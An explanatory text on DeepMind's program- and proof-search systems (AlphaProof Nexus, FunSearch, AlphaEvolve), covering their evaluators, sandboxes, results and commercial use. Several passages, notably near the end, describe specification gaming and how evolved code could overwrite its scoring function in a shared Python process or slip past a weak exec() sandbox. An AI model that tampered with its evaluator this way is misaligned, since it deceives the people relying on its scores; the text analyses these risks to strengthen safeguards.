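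None of these drafts could pass as a finished proof, because each still contained `sorry`. But an LLM had rated them highly, even though it was instructed to penalise drafts that leave out the main idea. The system uses these ratings to choose which drafts to work on next, so a misleading draft can waste a lot of computing, but it can't become an accepted theorem. In mathematics written without a formal checker, a person would have to notice the missing step.

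### The limits on proof search

The five limits are much looser on what these systems can propose than on what they can get accepted:

| Limit | AlphaProof | AlphaProof Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | Any text, as a tactic | Any Lean code in the marked regions of a file |
| Model of consequences | Running the tactic in Lean | Compiling the file in Lean |
| Evaluator | Lean's kernel and a check of axioms, with a network guiding the search | The same kind of checks, plus a comparison with the original theorem; versions C and D also rate drafts with an LLM |
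| Place of execution | Lean, with limits on time, resources and the size of numbers | Lean inside a sandbox |
| Route to the world | Proofs that people read and grade | Proofs that people publish after reviewing the statement |

AlphaProof Nexus runs Lean in isolated Docker containers. Tsoukalas and colleagues explain that this lets them check generated code without "risking execution of malicious code". The containers protect against code that does something harmful while Lean compiles it, whether or not the proof is valid. Lean's kernel would reject an invalid proof even without them.

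## Searching for one function: FunSearch

Lean accepts or rejects a proof, but it doesn't measure how close a failed attempt came. For many other problems, a short program can measure how good any answer is. FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in December 2023, searches for solutions to such problems by having an LLM write Python code, running the code, and scoring the output. The LLM writes only one function, and people write the rest of the program, called the skeleton, which stays fixed during the search.

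### Why search for a program

One of FunSearch's results is a set of 237,984 vectors, each a list of 24 numbers. A direct search would have to choose all of these vectors so that they fit together. FunSearch instead found a function of about 20 lines that generates the whole set when the skeleton runs it.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons for searching for programs. Good answers to structured problems often follow a pattern, and a program can describe a pattern briefly. People can read the program and learn from it, which is hard to do with a list of 237,984 vectors. A program can also handle new cases, such as a longer list of items to pack.

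### Cap sets by hand

The team's main test was the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. Three vectors add up to zero modulo 3 if the total in every position is a multiple of 3. For example, 01, 12 and 20 add up to 3 in both positions, so a cap set can't contain all three. The problem is to find the largest cap set with vectors of a given length n, called the dimension.

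FunSearch's skeleton builds a cap set greedily. A priority function gives every vector a number, and the skeleton repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. It breaks ties in dictionary order.

If the priority function returns 0 for every vector, dictionary order decides everything. In two dimensions the skeleton then does the following:

| Vector | Decision | Forbidden triple |
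|---|---|---|
| 00 | Take | |
| 01 | Take | |
| 02 | Skip | 00, 01, 02 |
| 10 | Take | |
| 11 | Take | |
| 12 | Skip | 10, 11, 12 |
| 20 | Skip | 00, 10, 20 |
| 21 | Skip | 01, 11, 21 |
| 22 | Skip | 00, 11, 22 |

The result has four vectors, which is the maximum. In three dimensions, where the maximum is nine, the same method takes only eight: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Every other vector then completes a forbidden triple.

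A better priority function closes the gap. This one, written by hand as an illustration, prefers vectors whose last entry equals the sum of the squares of the first two, modulo 3:

```
def priority(v, n):
    x, y, z = v
    return 1 if (x*x + y*y - z) % 3 == 0 else 0
```

It gives priority 1 to 000, 011, 021, 101, 112, 122, 201, 212 and 222. No three of these add up to zero, so the skeleton takes all nine.

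With a constant priority, the skeleton always selects the vectors that contain only 0s and 1s, which gives 2^n vectors in n dimensions, or 256 in eight. FunSearch has to evolve a function that does better in dimensions where nobody knows the best pattern.

### The evolutionary loop

A user gives FunSearch a skeleton, a scoring function and a simple first version of the function to improve. FunSearch copies this first version into several separate populations, called islands, and then repeats these steps:

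1. It picks an island at random.
2. It picks two functions from that island, favouring high scores and, among functions with identical results, shorter code.
3. It writes a prompt with the weaker function first, labelled `priority_v0`, and the stronger one second, labelled `priority_v1`. The prompt ends with the first line of `priority_v2`, and the LLM continues the text by writing the rest of that function.
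4. It puts the new function into the skeleton and runs the program on the test inputs, such as n = 8. It discards functions that crash, give invalid output, or exceed the limits on time and memory.
5. It stores the surviving function and its scores on the same island.

In step 2, FunSearch first groups the functions that have the same score on every test input. It picks group i with probability

exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

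where s is a group's average score and T controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. In the published pseudocode, T starts at 0.1 and falls towards zero as the island collects 30,000 functions, then returns to 0.1. A lead of 0.1 points makes a group 2.7 times as likely to be picked at the start of this cycle, and 7.4 times as likely halfway through.

Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest. It restarts each one with the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island. Without these restarts, an island could get stuck with similar functions that small changes can't improve.

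AlphaZero and AlphaProof improved by training their networks on the results of their searches. FunSearch doesn't train its LLM, so all progress during a run is in the stored functions. The team used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 model adapted for code.

The results took about a million LLM samples. A typical run used 15 copies of the LLM and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, repeating an experiment with two million samples from StarCoder, an open model, would take two days and cost about $800 to $1,400.

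### A cap set of 512 vectors

FunSearch matched the largest known cap sets in three to seven dimensions and beat the record in eight:

| Dimensions | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant priority | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Previous record | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
| FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

Only 4 of 140 runs found the set of 512. The previous record came from a complicated method of combining smaller cap sets, and nobody had given FunSearch that method. The researchers studied the evolved function and worked out a simpler description of the new set as four groups of 128 vectors.

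Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap sets grow as the dimension increases. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has cₙ vectors, the capacity C is the value that cₙ^(1/n) approaches as n increases, so cₙ grows roughly like C^n. The 0-and-1 vectors show that C is at least 2, and the best proven upper bound is 2.756. The 512 vectors give a lower bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is below the existing record of 2.2180.

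To raise the lower bound, the team searched for admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch first found a set of 792 vectors in 12 dimensions that raised the bound to 2.2184. The function that generated this set treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. When the researchers checked the set, they found that rotating the three entries within any group left the set unchanged.

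They then rewrote the skeleton to build only sets with this symmetry. Narrowing the search space in this way let FunSearch handle much larger dimensions, and it found the set of 237,984 vectors, which raised the bound to 2.2202. (A similar LLM-based search by other researchers has since reached 2.2203.)

Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the rise in the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 as the largest improvement in 20 years. In 1,000 dimensions, it makes the guaranteed size of a cap set about 2.7 times as large. The lower bound is still far from the upper bound of 2.756.

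### Packing bins

The team also used FunSearch on online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a bin before seeing the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the bin with the least space left that can still hold it.

In one set of tests, each bin holds 150 units and items measure 20 to 100. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has 59 units left and another has 100. Best fit puts it in the first bin, which leaves 19 units, too few for any item. The functions that FunSearch evolved usually put an item in the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight. Otherwise they tend to use one that will still have a useful amount of space left.

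The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. The first two columns use the item sizes above, and the other two use sizes drawn from a distribution that resembles many real scheduling problems:

| Rule | 120 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit (first bin with room) | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
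| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

FunSearch evolved its rules on lists of 120 and 5,000 items, so the results on longer lists show that the rules can also work on lists longer than those used to evolve them. In a separate test, all ten runs beat both standard rules, first fit and best fit. But the items were simulated, and the standard rules are simple and don't adapt to the expected item sizes.

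### Davis's review and the role of the skeleton

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. He saw no clear case that it had contributed much more to mathematics than earlier AI systems, though he noted that he knew very little of the mathematics. He found the discovery of the symmetry more interesting, but gave almost all the credit for it to Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team.

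Davis's main criticism was that the LLM does little mathematics. It receives two functions and writes a third. Its prompt includes neither the skeleton nor the program's purpose, so even a model that could solve the cap set problem outright would have no opportunity to do so.

This is slightly overstated, because the first version of the priority function has a comment that mentions "the cap set". But the prompt leaves out the greedy algorithm, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with Davis about the LLM's role. They describe the LLM as a source of varied programs with occasional interesting ideas, and think it uses little context about the problem.

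If the LLM understands so little, the skeleton and the evolutionary loop must account for much of the success. The team tested this by removing or replacing parts of FunSearch and searching for a symmetric admissible set of 3,003 vectors in 15 dimensions:

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier function per prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
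| Only the starting prompt, with no evolution | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random code changes instead of an LLM | 0 of 5 |

Removing the skeleton or the evolution lowered the average score the most, though five runs are too few to separate the top versions. Without a skeleton, the LLM had to write code that listed all the possible vectors in order. A greedy step still removed the conflicting vectors, so this version kept some human-written structure.

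The skeleton also gives the search a good start. Davis reports, from figures the team sent him, that the first function in the best run fell 1,161 vectors short of the full set of 3,003. The skeleton therefore found 1,842 vectors before the LLM contributed anything. The run was 468 short after 840 LLM calls and 75 short after 88,548, and it found the full set after about 1.7 million.

Random changes got further than the team expected, which also suggests that the skeleton and the loop matter. But the researchers had to design the changes by hand, with FunSearch's best programs in mind. After more than 50 million programs, none of these runs came within 240 vectors of the full set. The search was therefore much faster with the LLM and reached results that it didn't reach with random changes.

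Davis also questioned whether such a simple skeleton was the best choice. He suggested priorities that depend on the vectors already chosen, or search methods that can swap vectors in and out. The supplement partly answers the first suggestion, since the team had tried functions that take the current set into account and found that these functions did no better. It doesn't report tests of the other search methods.

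Davis also asked whether DeepMind had tried reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind AlphaZero. Alhussein Fawzi, one of the lead researchers, wrote back that the team had first used it to search for the vectors directly, but that it didn't scale to large problems. They hadn't tried using it to search for functions.

Davis expected FunSearch to remain a niche technique, partly because it needs a fast evaluator, a score that rewards partial progress, and a skeleton with one part to improve. Romera-Paredes and colleagues list the same conditions and note that proofs don't meet them because it's unclear how to score an unfinished proof.

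The approach has spread more than Davis predicted. In December 2024, Fawzi and Romera Paredes updated *FunSearch* (2023), DeepMind's announcement, to cover programming contests that ask for the best approximate solution. People wrote the main program and an LLM evolved the function that guides it, and the resulting solutions beat those of top competitors. In a talk also titled *FunSearch* (2026), Omar Fawzi, another member of the original team, says that the approach is very widely used and that its successor, AlphaEvolve, has contributed to hundreds of mathematical problems. He also calls choosing a good skeleton "crucial".

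### What contains the code

AlphaDev's designers left out the instructions its sorting programs would have needed to open a file. In FunSearch, the LLM can write any Python code in the body of its function, so the environment that runs the code, rather than the search space, limits what it can do.

Omar Fawzi points out that the skeleton guarantees a valid cap set, because it rejects any vector that would complete a forbidden triple. Whatever priorities the function returns, the worst result is a small set. This guarantee assumes that the function only returns numbers, but the skeleton doesn't stop it from doing other things before it returns them, such as deleting a file.

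FunSearch relies on a sandbox to prevent that kind of harm. According to the supplement, the sandbox is meant to prevent programs from doing unwanted things, such as connecting to the internet or using too much memory, and to stop programs that run too long. The pseudocode sets a time limit of 30 seconds. Neither the paper nor the supplement explains how the sandbox enforces these rules, so outsiders can't judge how well it would work.

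DeepMind's public code includes the evolutionary loop but not the sandbox, which the team ran on its internal computer system. Anyone using the code has to supply a sandbox and an LLM. Two groups could therefore run the same search over the same space but face very different risks.

A sandbox doesn't protect the score, because the evolved function runs in the same program as the scoring code, and FunSearch takes the score from that program's output. Python lets a function replace other functions while a program runs, so an evolved function could replace the scoring code with a line that returns a huge number. FunSearch would then keep the function and show it to the LLM as a good example.

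For cap sets, a separate check can catch this. For any two vectors, exactly one other vector completes a forbidden triple, so a short program can go through all 130,816 pairs in the set of 512 and confirm that the completing vector is absent each time.

The five limits for FunSearch are:

| Limit | FunSearch |
|---|---|
| Candidate set | Any Python code in the body of one function |
| Model of consequences | Running the program, which is exact for the inputs tried |
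| Evaluator | Scoring code that people write for each problem |
| Place of execution | A sandbox with limits on time, memory and internet access |
| Route to the world | Mathematical results that people study and publish, or rules that people can install in other software |

The last limit matters most for bin packing. A cap set is only a list of vectors, but a company that schedules its computing jobs with an evolved packing rule will run that code outside FunSearch's sandbox. Many of the published rules have fewer than ten lines of working code, so a programmer can read one before installing it and see that it only does arithmetic on the sizes of the item and the bins.

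## Evolving whole programs: AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite several parts of a program at once, in any programming language, whereas FunSearch can rewrite only one Python function. Both systems have an LLM propose code and build on the versions that score best. Google runs code from AlphaEvolve in its data centres and uses it to train its Gemini models. In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its Cloud customers, who run the proposed programs on machines they choose.

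### From one function to a marked file

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that introduced the system, compare it with FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function | A whole file |
| Length | Up to 10–20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many AI chips at once |
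| LLM samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger LLM | None | Better results |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, background and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several |

DeepMind changed all of these together, so the table doesn't show how much the wider search space contributed.

A user decides what AlphaEvolve may change by adding comments that mark the start and end of each open block. A tutorial from Google uses the problem of packing 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

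```
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def construct_packing(n, random_seed):
    ...   # choose the centres and radii
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

def evaluate(...):
    ...   # check for overlaps, add up the radii
```

The code outside the markers acts as the skeleton. AlphaEvolve can try any way of placing the circles, but it can't edit the check for overlaps. A user can mark one short function or nearly the whole program, so the user now sets the width of the search space.

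AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a program from its database to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and their output. The user can add instructions, equations or research papers.
3. The LLM replies with a list of search-and-replace edits to the current program.
4. The software applies the edits and runs the new program to score it.
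5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

The LLM can make several edits at once, which matters because a change in one part of a program often requires a change in another. In an example from the white paper, the LLM adds layers to an image classifier and changes its training method. FunSearch could make both changes only if they fell inside the single function it evolved.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve its prompts. The LLM writes extra instructions and context for later prompts, and AlphaEvolve stores these in a separate database, much as it does with programs.

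AlphaEvolve often scores programs in stages, so that weak ones fail early. Suppose a quick test takes one minute, the full test takes ten hours, and 5% of candidates pass the quick one. Running the full test on all 1,000 candidates would take 10,000 hours, but running the quick test first reduces the total to about 517. Filtering candidates this way helps make it practical to use as much as 100 hours of computing on one candidate.

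AlphaEvolve can also work with several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that using several often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs good in different ways give the LLM more varied examples. An LLM can supply some scores, for instance by rating how simple a program is.

### Searching for a search algorithm

AlphaTensor looked for faster ways to multiply matrices by playing a game in which each move added one multiplication. AlphaEvolve works on the same problem by writing a program that searches for faster methods.

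The starting program fills the lists u, v and w with random numbers. It then adjusts all of them gradually to reduce a loss, which measures how far the lists are from a correct algorithm:

‖T − Σᵣ u⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ v⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ w⁽ʳ⁾‖².

T is the block of numbers that represents matrix multiplication, and r is the number of multiplications. Each term u ⊗ v ⊗ w is the block that AlphaTensor would subtract in one move. The loss is the sum of the squared differences over all cells, so a loss of zero means the algorithm is correct.

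A standard method of this kind tends to get stuck, or to settle on decimals that almost work. Over 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve changed the program in several places:

- It added a penalty to the loss for numbers far from a whole or half number. The penalty starts at zero and grows during the run, so the program can explore freely at first.
- It added random noise to the numbers, which fades as the run goes on, and sometimes replaced a number with a random one.
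- It changed the method that adjusts the numbers, and the range of settings to try.

The evaluator runs each evolved program from many random starting points. It scores the program on the fewest multiplications it reaches for each matrix size and on how often it reaches that number. It also rounds every number in the algorithm to the nearest integer or half-integer to make sure the algorithm is exact.

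For 4×4 matrices, this produced an algorithm with 48 multiplications:

| Method | Multiplications | Works for |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | All numbers |
| Strassen's method, used twice | 49 | All numbers |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 only |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | Real and complex numbers |

AlphaTensor's 47 is lower, but in ordinary arithmetic AlphaTensor had only matched Strassen's 49. AlphaEvolve was the first to beat his method in ordinary arithmetic in 56 years. Mathematicians already knew methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but nobody can apply them repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices. Saving one multiplication matters more when a program repeatedly splits a large matrix into blocks. Matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 take five rounds of splitting, so using 48 instead of 49 means about 10% fewer multiplications in total.

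AlphaEvolve's algorithm uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real. One complex multiplication usually takes three or four real multiplications, which cancels the advantage for a single pair of real 4×4 matrices. In June 2025 the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published an algorithm that also uses 48 multiplications but needs only rational numbers.

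AlphaEvolve also improved the record for 13 other matrix sizes. For example, it found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix using 90 multiplications instead of 93. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve offer the closest comparison in DeepMind's work between a narrow and a wide search space, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching over programs. AlphaTensor's moves could contain only small whole numbers, while AlphaEvolve's programs could use halves and complex numbers, so some of the gain may come from allowing more kinds of number.

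### Evolving only the loss function

Novikov and colleagues tested the wider search space more directly by switching off parts of AlphaEvolve. On the matrix problem, they compared the full system with five weaker versions:

- AlphaEvolve could change only the loss function, not the rest of the file.
- It always started from the original program, so nothing evolved.
- The prompt contained no background about the problem.
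- The prompts didn't evolve.
- A single small LLM wrote all the code, in place of the usual mix of a small and a large one.

All five versions did worse than the full system. The loss-only version matters most here because, like FunSearch, it evolves a single function, but it keeps AlphaEvolve's stronger LLMs and prompts. Its lower score suggests that the wider search space itself helped. That space let the full system evolve changes outside the loss function, including the noise and the new method for adjusting the numbers.

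The evidence is limited because the white paper shows the results as curves averaged over three runs and tests the loss-only version on one problem. The starting file was also simple. If an expert had written a better program around the loss function, narrowing the search to that function might have hurt the results less. A narrow search can even work better when people already know where to look, as with FunSearch's symmetric sets.

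The researchers also ran two of these tests, one without evolution and one without background, on the kissing number problem. The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. Both versions again did worse than the full system.

### Records in mathematics

In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls around the central one, one more than the previous record. This was one of more than 50 mathematical problems in the white paper. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. (A later study with the mathematician Terence Tao, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), covers 67 problems.)

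For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve again evolved search programs. Each program received the best answer so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at small refinements. Novikov and colleagues think a function that builds the answer directly, as in FunSearch, works better for highly symmetric answers, and a search program works better for others.

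In March 2026 researchers used AlphaEvolve to raise lower bounds on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(s, t) is the smallest number of people that guarantees either s people who all know each other or t people who are all strangers. R(3, 3) is 6. Five people are too few, because if they sit in a circle and each knows only their two neighbours, no three all know each other and no three are all strangers. One such example proves a lower bound, and a program can check it by going through every group. Google DeepMind's May 2026 impact report, *AlphaEvolve*, lists the Ramsey bounds among the system's records.

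### Four uses at Google

The white paper also describes four uses in Google's own computing. The gains are Google's figures:

| Use | What AlphaEvolve could change | Reported gain | What protects correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | A function that ranks machines | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | The function sees only machines that can run the job |
| Gemini training | A rule for splitting up matrix multiplications | 23% faster, with 1% less training time | The split doesn't change the mathematical operation |
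| TPU chip design | The description of an arithmetic circuit | Unnecessary bits removed | Verification methods and the chip's designers |
| Attention code | Code that a compiler had generated | 32% faster | Random tests, then a check by experts |

The scheduling problem resembles bin packing. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines, and each job needs some processor time and some memory. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if its processors are idle. Let c be the job's processor needs divided by what the machine has free, and m the same fraction for memory. AlphaEvolve's function gives each machine the score

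−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free | c | m | Score | Left after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 8 GB |
| B | 8 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.88 | 4 cores, 56 GB |
| C | 32 cores, 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 | 28 cores, 56 GB |

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and reach 2 only when c equals m. They count against B, where the job would leave plenty of memory with few cores to use it. The first two terms favour C, where the job takes up a small share of the machine.

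AlphaEvolve could have written almost any function here, but Borg uses only the number that the function returns. Borg first finds the available machines that can run the job, and the function then ranks them. A bad function could waste capacity, but it can't send a job to a machine that lacks the memory for it.

As with FunSearch's skeleton, this protection covers the scores but not the code that computes them. The function is short enough for a person to check, though, and can be seen, for example, to divide by zero, as printed, for a job that needs no memory.

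Google evolved the function in a simulator built on past workloads, tested it on recent workloads not used in the search, and installed it across all its data centres. Measurements after the launch agreed with the simulator's results. The original announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the function had by then been in use for more than a year. The team chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read and debug a short function.

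The training kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on a chip, has a similar protection. AlphaEvolve could change only the size of the pieces into which the kernel divides a matrix multiplication. A poor choice slows the kernel but doesn't change the intended calculation. The team timed each rule for choosing the size on real TPUs, using half of the matrix shapes collected from users, and kept the other half for a final test.

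The circuit and the attention code had no such protection, because AlphaEvolve edited the calculation itself. The circuit was already highly optimised, and other software later in Google's design process independently found the same simplification. AlphaEvolve contributed by finding it earlier, in a form engineers could read.

Attention is the central calculation in most LLMs. AlphaEvolve edited a compiler's low-level version of it for one widely used model, and also sped up the code that prepares its inputs and outputs by 15%. During the search, AlphaEvolve compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. Such tests can miss rare errors, so experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

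### Gemini speeds up its own training

Gemini models wrote the new kernel rule, which makes training Gemini faster. Novikov and colleagues call this a novel instance of Gemini optimising its own training. Later Gemini models can in turn run inside AlphaEvolve.

Training time fell by a measured 1%. The 23% figure applies only to the kernel. If the kernel does 23% more work in the same time, its running time falls by about 19%. For that to cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1%.

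Faster training also doesn't make a model better at writing code unless someone uses the saved time for more training or research. The white paper describes the gains so far as moderate and says each cycle of the loop takes months. Saving engineers' time may matter more here than saving computing time. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to tune the kernel from several months to days, though Google DeepMind's announcement says tuning previously took weeks.

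Outsiders can build a small version of this loop. *Evolving LLM fine-tuning hyperparameters with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, a walkthrough on a Google forum, uses AlphaEvolve to fine-tune Gemma 4, one of Google's open models. AlphaEvolve evolves a function that returns a list of training settings, and the loop tests each candidate with a real training run of 200 steps. By default, it tries 20 candidates.

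### What Google has reported since

In its May 2026 report, Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It also credits AlphaEvolve with cutting by 20% the extra data that Spanner, Google's database system, writes to storage, and with finding a better caching policy in two days instead of months.

Other claims concern science and engineering. AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also improved a neural network that looks for ways to run an electricity grid within its physical limits, raising the share of cases in which the network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The report doesn't mention any grid operator using the network.

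Google has a separate system for scientific software called ERA, which Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 as *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. *CVEvolve* (2026), a project on algorithms for scientific data, cites the paper alongside FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. ERA returns to the tree search used in AlphaGo, but its tree contains versions of a program instead of board positions. The search selects the version an LLM should rewrite next. This requires a score for each version, such as how well it predicts unseen data.

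### Customers run the code

*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025, and the system became generally available on 9 July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes results from customers. The payments company Klarna says it doubled the speed of a training pipeline after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. FM Logistic reports warehouse routes 10.4% better than its previous, heavily optimised ones.

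InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out that all such figures come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. Some outside evidence supports the method, but not the commercial results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system built on the same idea, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

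Google supplies the LLMs, the database and the prompts, while the customer supplies the evaluator and chooses where it runs. The customer's program requests a candidate from Google, runs it, and sends back the score. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, AlphaEvolve never runs the evaluator, and the customer is responsible for the evaluator's networking, security and access controls.

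This arrangement lets customers test code on special hardware or private data. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for instance, runs candidates on Frontier, its supercomputer. As a result, code from an LLM also runs in many places with different protections. The candidates can be large. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends a maximum of 50 files and about 5,000 lines per candidate.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends that an evaluator first check the code without running it, then test it in an isolated environment, and measure its performance only if it works correctly. The API reference adds a 30-minute time limit and a filter that rejects Python functions such as eval and exec, which run text as code. Such a filter blocks only what is on its list, so it doesn't replace isolation.

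Customers have to build these protections themselves, and Google's beginner tutorial is less strict. It runs candidates on the user's own computer in what it calls a "local exec() sandbox", but Python's exec function doesn't by itself stop code from reading files or using the network. The tutorial also says that Gemini can't change how a candidate is scored, but the markers only prevent edits to the scoring code. As with FunSearch, they don't stop a running candidate from interfering with that code if both share the same Python process.

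The LLM behind a customer's experiments can also change. Customers who don't choose a model get Google's default, which was Gemini 3.5 Flash for experiments created from 30 June 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 29 September. Google has scheduled the more powerful Gemini 4 Argon for 26 October. Existing experiments keep their model, but a new experiment with the same code and evaluator gets the new default. A stronger model may find a gap in the evaluator's protections that a weaker one missed.

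Writing the evaluator can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. By contrast, DeepMind's 2025 announcement says the team set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours.

### The limits on evolved programs

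The evaluator, the place of execution and the route to the world depend heavily on who runs AlphaEvolve:

| Limit | At Google | For Cloud customers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | Any code in the marked blocks | The same |
| Model of consequences | Running the program, sometimes in a simulator | Running the program, or a simulation that the customer builds |
| Evaluator | Tests and measurements, sometimes with ratings from an LLM | Whatever scoring code the customer writes |
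| Place of execution | Google's computers, including real TPUs | Anywhere from a laptop to a supercomputer |
| Route to the world | Data centres, chips and training software, after further checks | Whatever the customer does with the code |

In the examples from Google, people reviewed the results or the surrounding software limited what they could affect. Customers decide how many of these safeguards to keep. The software company JetBrains says its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the release. But customers can also hand much of the process to an AI coding assistant, which, according to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, can guide the set-up, run the evaluation loop and help put the best program into the customer's codebase.

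## When the search exploits its scorer

AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that score highest. A program can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator is wrong, and nothing in the search loop distinguishes the two cases. The second case is called specification gaming, in which a program exploits a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing what the evaluator's author intended.

Specification gaming doesn't require an LLM or any intention to deceive. In 2002, two researchers at the University of Sussex let a computer evolve a physical circuit that was supposed to oscillate. One of the winning circuits worked as a radio, picking up a signal from a nearby computer instead of oscillating by itself.

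### Why a wider search needs a better evaluator

An evaluator has less to check when the search can only produce a narrow set of candidates. AlphaTensor's evaluator only had to check whether the board was all zeros, because the moves could only subtract. AlphaDev's designers made a small set of tests reliable by removing instructions that could have let incorrect programs pass. When the candidates are whole programs, the evaluator has to check everything that a narrower set would have guaranteed, including conditions that nobody thought to write down.

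A long search also turns up rare flaws. Suppose an evaluator wrongly gives full marks to one candidate in a million. If a search scores N independent candidates, the chance that it meets at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N,

which is 0.1% for 1,000 candidates and 63% for a million, roughly the number FunSearch tried. Evolution makes this worse, because the LLM goes on to imitate any faulty program that scores well.

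The evaluators in DeepMind's systems differ in how much a good score proves. From most to least exact, they are:

| Evaluator | What a good score proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules | The player won this game | Estimates of unfinished games |
| Proof kernel | The formal statement is true in every case it covers | The statement may not mean what its author intended |
| Exact arithmetic | This particular object has the property | The property may be the wrong one |
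| Finite tests | The program is right on the inputs tried | All other inputs |
| Simulator | The program does well in the simulation | Differences between the simulation and reality |
| An LLM's judgement | An LLM found the answer convincing | Almost anything |

Some evaluators fall between these rows. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Many require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a decimal. The software accepts a formula if its value agrees with the known decimal to 20 digits, or to fewer if nobody has confirmed that many.

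Agreement to 20 digits is strong evidence but not proof. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number, but it differs from 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so the two agree when rounded to 20 digits. The team therefore treats a match as a high-confidence conjecture.

A model could also game HorizonMath by fitting a meaningless formula to the decimal or by returning the decimal itself. To prevent this, the prompts show at most five significant figures, and an LLM checks each answer for forbidden shortcuts such as hard-coded constants. The evaluator is otherwise exact, but LLM review is the least exact kind of check in the table.

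### A condition checked at eleven points

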